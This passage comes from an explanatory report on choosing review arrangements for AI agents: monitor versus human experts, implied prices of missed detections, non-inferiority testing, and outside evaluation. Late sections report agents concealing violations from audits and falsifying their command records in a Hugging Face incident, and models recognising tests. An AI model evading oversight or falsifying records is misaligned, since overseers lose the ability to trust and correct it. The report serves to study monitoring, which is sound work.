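Their model includes the cost of follow-up tests after a false alarm but not the anxiety the alarm causes. The AI alone raises about 2,870 more false alarms than the AI with a radiologist. Their recommendation would fit their threshold if each extra false alarm did at least S$400 of harm that the model leaves out. A health service could debate whether S$400 is reasonable more easily than a general concern about automation.

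The health gain from using the AI alone is uncertain. The researchers say this option reduces late-stage cancers the most, but their results show 126 late-stage cancers with it and 116 with double reading.

### A ceiling on misses or false alarms

Some managers would rather set a limit than put a price on a missed detection. They might decide to tolerate at most 20 missed sessions a month, then look for the cheapest way to stay within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson took a similar approach to statistical tests in 1933, fixing the rate of one type of error and making the other as rare as possible.

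A ceiling on missed detections still implies a price for a miss, which is how much the lowest possible cost rises when the company allows one fewer miss. In this table, the monitor reads every session and the experts read as few as possible.

| Most misses allowed | What the experts read | Cost per month | Implied price of the last miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74% of sessions with production access | $97,600 | $9,259 |
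| 30 | All sessions with production access and 21% of the rest | $620,000 | $75,397 |
| 20 | All sessions with production access and 52% of the rest | $1.37 million | $75,397 |
| 5 | Everything | $2.505 million | $75,397 |

Someone might choose a ceiling of 30 over 40 because it sounds safer, without realising that it raises the monthly cost more than sixfold and the implied price of a missed detection eightfold. Calculating that price before agreeing on the ceiling avoids this mistake.

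The company may also not be able to tell whether it is staying within the ceiling. In the earlier example, it read 5,900 random unflagged sessions and still could not tell whether the monitor had missed 10 sessions or 147.

A ceiling on false alarms makes sense when investigators can handle only so many. But a ceiling of 1,000 gives no weight to the first 1,000 false alarms and rules out any more, even though the company could hire another investigator. If it did so and sent some sessions to the vendor's monitor, it would have to handle about 225 more false alarms for each extra detection. Keeping the ceiling at 1,000 therefore makes sense only if a miss is less than 225 times as bad as a false alarm, or if the company can't find more investigators.

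### Minimax regret

If the company can give only the lowest and highest plausible values of a miss, it can choose the arrangement that would look least bad in hindsight. For each arrangement, the total loss at a value of v per miss is

total loss = cost + v × misses

An arrangement's regret for a given v is the difference between its loss and the loss under the best arrangement for that v. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the arrangement whose largest regret is smallest.

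| Arrangement | Largest regret if a miss costs $0 to $100,000 | Largest regret if a miss costs $0 to $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Targeted review | $0.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Both read everything, either flag counts | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Targeted review is best for the first range, and having both read everything is best for the second. The best choice changes when the top of the range reaches about $155,000. The rule doesn't require the company to say how likely each value is, but the result depends entirely on the two ends of the range, which are often the figures people have thought about least.

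The company could reduce its largest regret further by mixing arrangements. For the wider range, the experts could read every session with production access and a random 60% of the rest, which would lower the largest regret to about $1.6 million. One drawback of the rule is that adding an arrangement the company would never choose can change which of the others comes out best, because the new arrangement may have the lowest loss at one end of the range, which raises the regret of the others there.

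### When some misses are much worse than others

All the calculations so far treat misses as equally bad. Suppose instead that 10 of the 200 harmful sessions are severe, such as the deletion of a customer database, and that the company considers each one 100 times as bad as an ordinary harmful session. It can then weight sensitivity by severity:

weighted sensitivity = total weight of the harmful sessions caught ÷ total weight of all harmful sessions

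If the monitor catches 3 of the 10 severe sessions, each weighted 100, and 147 of the 190 others, its weighted sensitivity is (300 + 147) ÷ (1,000 + 190), or 38%. If the experts catch 9 severe sessions and 171 others, theirs is 90%. Without weights, the figures are 75% and 90%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 15.

The right arrangement also depends on where the severe sessions are. If all 10 have production access, targeted review catches about 9 of them and is worth its cost if avoiding an ordinary miss is worth at least $196. Having both read everything is still worthwhile only if that value is at least $75,400. If severe sessions are no more likely than other harmful sessions to have production access, targeted review catches only about half of them, and having both read everything becomes worthwhile at about $5,100 per ordinary miss. Finding out where severe harm can happen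 may therefore matter more to the company than agreeing on a price.

Weighted sensitivity has two weaknesses. The weight of 100 is a judgement, and with a weight of 10 the monitor would score 61%. The result also depends on only ten severe sessions. Catching 3 of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate from 11% to 60%, and catching 9 of 10 is consistent with a rate from 60% to 98%. Staging a larger number of severe sessions would narrow both ranges.

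### Rare catastrophes

Severity weights don't help much with a harm that has never happened. Suppose the company fears a session that would cost $1 billion, and that only an agent with production access could cause it. The monitor would catch 30% of such sessions, and experts would catch 90% of those it missed. Targeted review would then cut the chance of missing one from 70% to 7%. It costs $125,000 more a month than the monitor alone, so it would pay for itself on this risk alone if such sessions occurred at a rate of

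$125,000 ÷ (0.63 × $1 billion) = 0.0002 a month

or about once every 420 years. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one a year. The company's records therefore can't show whether the true rate is above or below break-even, and the decision rests on a guess.

Anyone can also justify more review by assuming a larger loss. A $100 billion catastrophe would make targeted review worthwhile even if it happened once in 42,000 years.

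The same problem arises when there is no single catastrophe but losses vary enormously in size. Suppose every miss costs at least $10,000, and the share of misses that cost more than x dollars is (10,000 ÷ x)^a. When a is greater than 1, the average loss is

$10,000 × a ÷ (a − 1)

With a = 1.5 the average loss is $30,000, which favours targeted review. With a = 1.1 it is $110,000, which favours having both read everything. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Yet in a month with 50 misses, the company would expect only 0.05 losses above $1 million with a = 1.5 and 0.3 with a = 1.1. Most months would have none either way, so the company would need years of records to tell the two values apart, and its agents would probably have changed by then.

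The company can still stage the acts it fears most and see which arrangement catches them. If the monitor misses nine out of ten staged attempts to disable backups, that is a reason to have experts check such sessions, even if nobody can say how often a real attempt will occur.

### Whether to put a price on a miss

One argument for stating a price is that every choice of arrangement implies one. A company that chooses targeted review acts as if avoiding a miss is worth between $9,300 and $75,400. A similar question arose about NICE, the body that advises on which treatments the health service in England should provide. Towse (2002), in *Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, discusses whether NICE's past decisions implied a threshold of around £30,000 per QALY. Towse observes that thresholds involve rationing whether implicit or explicit, and need public support to be acceptable.

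An unstated price can also lead to waste. If the company pays $75,000 for each extra detection while another team can't get $5,000 to prevent a similar harm, moving the money to that team would prevent 15 times as many harms. Nobody will notice this waste if neither team has worked out its price per harm prevented.

However, a choice reveals the price people put on a missed detection only if they knew the costs and detection counts and could have chosen any of the options. A manager who picks targeted review because a customer's contract requires it has not revealed what a miss is worth.

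People who object to pricing are often thinking of decisions about individuals rather than policy. Merino (2002), a practising physician, argues that cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out ethical beliefs that matter in the care of individuals. He thinks doctors should use it when they make policy but not when they treat a patient. The company could likewise use a price for missed detections to decide how many sessions experts read, but an expert who finds an agent leaking one customer's records should not calculate whether protecting that customer is worth the cost.

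A broader objection is that no saving can justify some harms. If the company applied this principle to every miss, it would never stop adding reviewers. Even if the monitor and the experts both read everything, they would still miss five harmful sessions a month. A second group of experts reading everything could reduce that to 0.5, at about $556,000 for each extra detection, and a third group would cost far more per detection. The principle is more workable if the company limits it to a few named harms. For example, the company could require experts to read every session in which an agent can alter the training of another model, whatever that costs, and use prices for the other sessions.

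The company saves $2.375 million a month by switching to targeted review from having both the AI monitor and human reviewers read everything. But many of the 31.5 additional misses may hurt customers or strangers who never agreed to the change. The company's losses understate that harm, because it may never have to compensate those people and can't lose more than it owns. It could ask what the people at risk would accept, or pay for insurance that compensates them, but neither is possible if they can't be identified in advance.

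People put at risk without their consent have a claim to know how the company reviews its agents and to have a say in the price or ceiling it uses. Their lack of consent doesn't show that the company must pay for every possible detection, since any arrangement leaves some people at risk.

### The gross-disproportion test

British safety law has a way of favouring the people at risk without ignoring cost. Employers must reduce risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". In Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The duty covers health and safety, so it would not apply to most data leaks, but the company could adopt the same reasoning. It would take a precaution unless

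cost > D × value of the harm avoided

where D is the disproportion factor. Neither the judgment nor the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 sets a number for it. The factors below are illustrative.

| Disproportion factor | Targeted review required if a miss is worth at least | Having both read everything required if a miss is worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary break-even) | $9,259 | $75,397 |
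| 3 | $3,086 | $25,132 |
| 10 | $926 | $7,540 |

The test still needs a price, because the company can't tell whether a cost is out of proportion without knowing what a miss is worth. But it makes an error in that price less likely to leave people unprotected. This is useful when the organisation that estimates the harm also pays for the precaution, since it has an incentive to estimate low.

The drawback is that a high factor can divert money from better uses. If a miss is valued at $7,540 and D is 10, the company has to pay up to $75,400 for a detection even if it could prevent ten similar harms elsewhere for the same total. The factor does more good if it increases the total safety budget than if it only moves money within a fixed one.

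### Giving up detections and gaining them

A company whose experts already read everything would make the same comparison in reverse. If it switched to targeted review and kept the monitor, it would save about $75,400 for each detection it gave up. It would need to decide whether that saving has to exceed what it would pay to gain a detection, or only match it.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. O'Brien, Gertsen and colleagues (2002), in *Is there a kink in consumers' threshold value for cost-effectiveness*, reviewed studies that measured both amounts for the same benefit and found that the amount demanded was larger in every study.

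| Type of study | Number of studies | Amount people would accept ÷ amount they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 7 | 3.2 to 89.4 |
| Health care | 2 | 1.9 to 6.4 |
| Safety | 4 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| Experiments | 7 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

They suggest that the threshold for accepting a health loss might need to be higher than the one for buying a health gain. On a plot of cost against health, the threshold is usually a straight line through the origin, but it would then have a kink there.

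Suppose the invented company would pay $50,000 to gain a detection. If it would accept the same amount to lose one, it should switch from experts to targeted review, which would save $75,400 for each detection lost. If it demanded twice as much to lose one, it should keep the experts. The two choices would be equally good at a ratio of about 1.5, and the safety studies found ratios above and below that. Two companies with identical agents, costs and values could therefore choose differently only because one started with experts and the other with a monitor.

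Dowie (2004), in *Why cost-effectiveness should trump (clinical) effectiveness*, argues that anyone who accepts a threshold for gains should apply the same rule to losses. Money saved on one treatment can buy more health for other patients. *Caveat emptor NICE* addresses the objection that this rule deprives patients of something they already have. It replies that people who fall ill in the future never had the old treatment, so they have no right to it that anyone could take away. Patients who don't yet know which illness they will get should prefer the rule that produces the most health overall.

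That reply works less well for the company. Its current customers may have signed up because experts read every session, and they would lose that protection. The savings might also go to shareholders instead of to other safety work, and then nobody at risk would benefit.

Eckermann (2015), in *Kinky thresholds revisited*, reaches a kinked threshold without relying on people's dislike of losses. His argument is that most budgets contain inefficient programmes. An organisation that needs money should first cut the programme that achieves least per dollar, so giving up detections makes sense only if it saves more per detection than that cut would. For gains, he uses a threshold derived by Pekarsky:

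threshold for gains = 1 ÷ (1/n + 1/d − 1/m)

Here n, d and m are costs per unit of benefit: n for the best programme the organisation could expand, d for the services it would displace to pay for something new, and m for the least efficient programme it could cut.

Suppose that for the company n is $20,000 per harm avoided, d is $50,000 and m is $100,000. It should then pay at most about $16,700 to gain a detection, but give one up only if that saves at least $100,000. If it used only the monitor, it would add targeted review, which costs $9,300 per detection, and stop there. If the monitor and the reviewers already read everything, it would keep that arrangement for now and cut the $100,000 programme first. If all its programmes were equally efficient, n, d and m would be the same, and so would the two thresholds. On this account, the gap between the thresholds is a sign that the company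 should allocate the rest of its budget more efficiently.

Researchers still disagree about which rule to use. *Risk aversion, trust in institutions and contingent valuation of healthcare services*, a Dutch study, supports separate thresholds for stopping and starting services. *Considering patient perspectives in economic evaluations of health interventions* finds no consensus. Health authorities do sometimes accept slightly worse outcomes at a much lower cost. The same paper describes how NICE recommended vinorelbine in 2002 as one option for advanced breast cancer, although the only British economic study at the time had found it much cheaper than the taxane drugs but slightly worse for quality of life.

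Published examples are rare, though. In *Much cheaper, almost as good* (2009), Nelson and colleagues reviewed 2,128 cost-effectiveness ratios from 887 publications, looking for treatments that saved at least $100,000 for each QALY lost. Only nine of the ratios (0.4%) qualified. The savings ranged from $122 to almost $12,000 per patient, and the health losses from the equivalent of eight hours to a week of healthy life. One example was watchful waiting instead of surgery for a hernia.

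*New and Dis-Improved* points out that clinical research has focused almost entirely on treatments that improve quality or leave it unchanged. Researchers may not have looked for cheaper and slightly worse ones, so the rarity of such trades doesn't prove that they are usually bad. AI monitors may make them far more common. For example, replacing the invented company's experts with its monitor would save about $83,000 for each detection lost.

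## Testing the choice in use and revisiting it

The company's estimates of miss rates and costs may prove wrong once an arrangement is in daily use. The company can limit the damage by testing the new arrangement before relying on it and by deciding in advance what evidence would make it return to the old one.

### Running the monitor silently

If the company's experts currently read every session, it can run the monitor silently before switching to targeted review. The monitor reads every session and staff store its flags, but the experts don't see them and work as before, so nobody loses protection during the test.

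The stored records show who flagged each session, so staff can calculate what any of the six arrangements would have caught without trying it. The monitor costs $5,000 for the month. It flags about 993 sessions that the experts do not, and about 15 of those are harmful. A separate reviewer should promptly check all the sessions that only the monitor flagged, which adds about $25,000.

Silent running also exposes practical faults that a test on stored records can miss, such as records that arrive late or are too long for the monitor to process. It can't show how people will behave after the switch. Experts who know that a monitor is checking the same sessions may read less carefully. Silent running also doesn't reveal sessions that both the monitor and the experts miss, so the company still needs staged sessions.

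### Setting a non-inferiority margin

Before the test starts, the company should write down which result would lead it to adopt the new arrangement. Otherwise, staff who want the saving can pick a favourable measure afterwards. The usual rule for replacing an expensive option with a cheaper one comes from the non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new option is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin.

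Suppose a supplier offers the company an improved monitor and claims that it catches 90% of harmful sessions, the same share as the experts. The company sets a margin of five percentage points for the loss in sensitivity relative to the experts. If the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −2 to 4 points, the monitor passes because the whole interval is below the margin. If it runs from 1 to 8 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes the margin. If it runs from 6 to 12 points, the monitor fails.

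The margin should be the largest loss the company would accept in return for the saving. If it has a price for a missed detection, it can calculate the loss at which the switch breaks even:

margin = monthly saving ÷ (value of avoiding one miss × harmful sessions a month)

Replacing the experts with a monitor saves $2,495,000 a month. The break-even margin is five points if avoiding a miss is worth $250,000, and about 17 points if it is worth $75,000. A company that wants to gain from the switch needs a smaller margin.

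The rule needs a separate limit for severe harm as well as the overall margin, because a five-point loss in sensitivity means missing ten more harmful sessions a month, and those could be all ten of the severe ones in the earlier example. It also needs a ceiling on false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every session would pass any test of sensitivity.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

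A small test can easily fail to find a large difference. Suppose the company tests its current monitor and its experts on 40 staged sessions. Both catch 27, the experts alone catch 9, the monitor alone catches 3, and both miss one. McNemar's statistic is (9 − 3)² ÷ 12, or 3.0, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance.

The experts caught 90% of the sessions and the monitor 75%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from one point in the monitor's favour to 31 points in the experts', so the company could truthfully report that it found no significant difference. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find one, so a supplier again has an incentive to test as little as possible. A non-inferiority trial removes this incentive because a small sample gives a wide interval, which will probably extend past the margin.

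### How many harmful sessions the test needs

If the improved monitor and the experts read the same harmful sessions and are in truth equally good, the number of sessions needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of sessions on which they disagree ÷ margin²

The 1.96 gives a monitor that is worse by exactly the margin only a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives an equally good monitor an 80% chance. If each side catches 90% and their misses are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of harmful sessions. For a five-point margin,

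n = 7.84 × 0.18 ÷ 0.05² = 565

With 565 sessions, the monitor passes if it catches at most eight fewer than the experts. Each session costs $100 to stage and $25 for an expert to read, so the test costs about $71,000. If the monitor and the experts tend to miss the same sessions and disagree on only 10%, 314 sessions are enough. If the monitor is actually two percentage points worse than the experts, the company needs about 1,700 sessions for the same chance of a pass, because that loss is closer to the margin. Halving the margin would also require four times as many sessions.

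The company should analyse the results only once, when the sample is complete. If staff check the results after each fifth of the sessions and stop at the first pass, a monitor that is worse by exactly the margin has about a 7% chance of passing instead of 2.5%.

### The MASAI trial

The largest test of this kind in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial whose main results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

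The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Some of these cancers grow after the mammogram, but others were already there and the readers missed them. This rate is a more direct sign of misses than the number of cancers found at screening, and it includes cancers that every reader overlooked. The trial allowed the AI group's rate to be up to 20% higher than the standard group's.

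| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end is just below the limit of 1.20. The result did not show a reduction, because the interval also includes an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* still reports that AI cuts later diagnoses by 12%.

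Either luck or a real benefit from AI also helped the trial pass. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. With so few cancers, an AI system exactly as good as double reading would have had less than a one-in-four chance of passing. To give such a system an 80% chance, the trial would have needed about 470 in each group.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant but harder to interpret. The published figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced in later years, and others might never have caused symptoms. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, Dr Lång, one of the researchers, calls for studies of later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness.

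In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support using AI alone. The invented company would also find the trial's design hard to copy, because it sees too few incidents. If a tenth of missed sessions lead to a visible incident, the monitor's misses produce about five incidents a month. If the company split its sessions between two equally good arrangements, it would need almost 16 years to reach 470 incidents in each group. It could answer a narrower question within weeks by using staged sessions.

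### Introducing the arrangement in stages

A monitor that passes its tests can still cause problems in use, so the company should start with a small share of the sessions where mistakes do the least damage. Each month, it could use only its present monitor to review 10,000 randomly chosen sessions without production access, while experts continue to read the rest. About 15 of the 10,000 would be harmful, and the monitor would miss about two more of those than the experts would. If the alerts reach the right people and investigators keep up, the company can extend the arrangement to half of the sessions without production access and then to all of them.

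Some random expert review should continue after that, because it can turn up kinds of harm that nobody thought to stage. Suppose experts read 500 random unflagged sessions a month, for $12,500. That sample is far too small to measure the miss rate. Even if the monitor stopped flagging sessions altogether, the sample would contain no harmful session about 37% of the time.

Staged sessions give a faster warning that the monitor has become worse at catching known kinds of harm. If the company runs 50 new ones a month, for $5,000, its monitor should catch about 38. The company could investigate whenever the monitor catches 30 or fewer. An unchanged monitor would score that low by chance in about one month in 70, but a monitor whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would do so in 94% of months. A fall to 65% would trigger an investigation in only about a quarter of months, so staff also need to look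 at the results over a longer period. With a year's 600 sessions, they could estimate sensitivity to within about 3.5 percentage points.

### The result that would reverse the choice

The company should state in advance how bad the monitor would have to become before the company would abandon targeted review. That threshold depends on how much it thinks a miss costs. The manager, who put the cost at $20,000, and the colleague, who put it at $60,000, could both accept targeted review but would disagree about when to abandon it.

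If a false alarm costs $100 and the monitor's sensitivity is s, having both the monitor and the experts read everything catches 126 × (1 − s) more harmful sessions than targeted review and costs about $2.56 million more. At the colleague's figure of $60,000 per miss, the extra review is worthwhile once s falls below about 66%, so the colleague would then bring back the experts. At the manager's figure of $20,000, it is never worthwhile, because each extra detection would cost more than $20,300 even if the monitor caught nothing. The manager would look for a better monitor instead.

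### Updates and changes in the work

Any test result applies only to the monitor, agents and sessions tested. It may no longer hold if a supplier updates the language model behind the monitor or the company gives its agents a new tool. Some models refused Hall and Thompson's task, and a company that switched to one of them without testing it first would have lost its monitoring.

Small losses can also accumulate. If the company compares each version of its monitor only with the previous one, five updates that each lose two points of sensitivity will lower it from 90% to 80%, even though each loss is well within a five-point margin. The company should therefore keep comparing new versions with the original standard.

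A monitor can become less effective when the mix of harms changes, even if the monitor itself stays the same. Suppose it catches 85% of one kind of harm and 45% of another, and the first kind makes up 150 of the 200 harmful sessions. Its overall sensitivity is 75%. If the two kinds become equally common, sensitivity falls to 65%, but the total number of flags drops only from 1,148 to 1,128, a change that staff watching the number of flags would probably not notice.

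There is no agreed way to detect such changes. According to *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), a March 2026 report by the US standards institute NIST found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use. The NIST report also found that reliable labels for live cases are often unavailable at scale.

A company can at least decide what will prompt a new test. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes a specification from the European standards body ETSI in which assessments start on a schedule and after a model update, a data shift or a performance anomaly. Each assessment compares new measurements with thresholds the organisation set beforehand.

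The tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. In an OpenAI study, models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so tests may be more reliable for ranking agents than for estimating how often they do harm.

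### Agents that hide what they do

Reviewing agents can change how they behave. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), an economics working paper, models an agent that chooses between authorised and unauthorised behaviour and can put effort into hiding what it did. The company that trains the agent decides how often to audit it and how heavily to penalise violations. In the model, more auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rules hide it better.

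Fewer detections therefore do not necessarily mean fewer violations. Suppose the invented company steps up its audits and harmful sessions fall from 200 to 180 a month, but the remaining agents hide their actions so well that the monitor's sensitivity drops from 75% to 50%. Detections then fall by 40%, from 150 to 90, while harmful sessions fall by only 10% and misses rise from 50 to 90.

Gans and Holden start from a standard result in the economics of crime, that people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking it. If auditors check 5% of sessions and always recognise a violation, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. Limited wealth caps the penalty for people. A company that writes an agent's training objective can set the penalty much higher, so rare audits can be enough.

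This works only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which sessions will be audited. Targeted review may fail the second condition, because an agent might learn that experts read only sessions with production access. The random expert check helps if the company draws the sample after the sessions end. To protect the evidence, Market Business News suggests keeping logs where the agent has no permission to change them.

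If an agent can erase the evidence, no penalty is large enough to deter it, so the company has to reduce the gain from breaking the rules or make hiding harder. It can reduce the gain by giving credit for stopping. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task and earns one point for appearing to finish it, but nothing if it stops or if auditors catch it cheating. The agent gains by cheating whenever it has some chance of escaping detection. If stopping earns 0.4 points, the agent gains by cheating only when that chance is above 40%.

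Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader never performed that check. Some agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their commands. The incident illustrates the mechanism, but the model is theoretical and does not estimate how often deployed agents hide their actions or how strongly they respond to audits.

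### Reviewers who lose skill

The experts can change too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Once they had the system, the centres used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

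Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

The study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the doctors may have been busier, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than before its introduction, which suggests something besides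 lost skill may have changed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, which was not a significant difference. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the interval around that result is consistent with a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

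If the invented company's experts lost the same proportion of their detections as the Polish doctors, their sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 71%. Targeted review would then add 10.6 detections to the monitor's instead of 13.5, and each would cost about $11,800 instead of $9,300. The company can watch for this decline by slipping staged sessions into the experts' queue and hiding the monitor's flags.

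Targeted review needs about nine full-time reviewers, compared with 167 for reading everything. A company that let the others go would also lose review capacity, and would have to hire and train replacements before it could reverse its decision.

### What outside evaluators would check

Someone judging the choice another organisation made has to know whether the organisation's figures are true. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess parts of its safety work from inside the company. One of the four, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove.

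*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally, that they would detect an agent running outside its developers' control, and that the company can trust the monitors themselves. Trust is in question because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. The proposal also covers whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately.

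An evaluator could check the invented company's coverage by comparing a list of every place its agents run with a list of the records its monitor receives. To check capability, the evaluator could stage harmful sessions that the company's staff have not seen, including some in which the agent tries to mislead the monitor.

The value of such checks depends on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

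Apollo plans to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. A reader should look for those explanations, because an evaluator who found no problem may not have had access to the records that would show one.

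### The decision record

The company should write down its decision so that a later manager or an outside evaluator can see what it assumed. The record should name the person who accepted the expected misses. Otherwise, each team can assume that another team did. If the invented company chose targeted review, its record might read as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Arrangements compared | All six, with the reason for ruling out each one the company rejected |
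| Monitor's miss rate | 25% (95% interval 20% to 31%), from 200 staged sessions |
| Experts' miss rate | 10% (7% to 15%), from 200 staged sessions in their ordinary queue |
| Expected misses | 36.5 a month, assuming that 60 of the 200 harmful sessions have production access |
| Monthly cost | $130,000 for reading, $109,600 for false alarms, $20,000 for integration, upkeep and testing, and $12,500 for the random expert check |
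| Implied price of a miss | Between about $10,000 and $81,000, with false alarms at $100 each |
| Accepted by | The head of engineering, by name, with the date and any objections |
| Result that would reverse the choice | Monitor sensitivity below 66% over a year of staged sessions, if a miss is worth $60,000 |
| Time needed to reverse it | The months it would take to hire and train about 160 reviewers |
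| Review date | In six months, or earlier if the agents, their tools or the monitor change |
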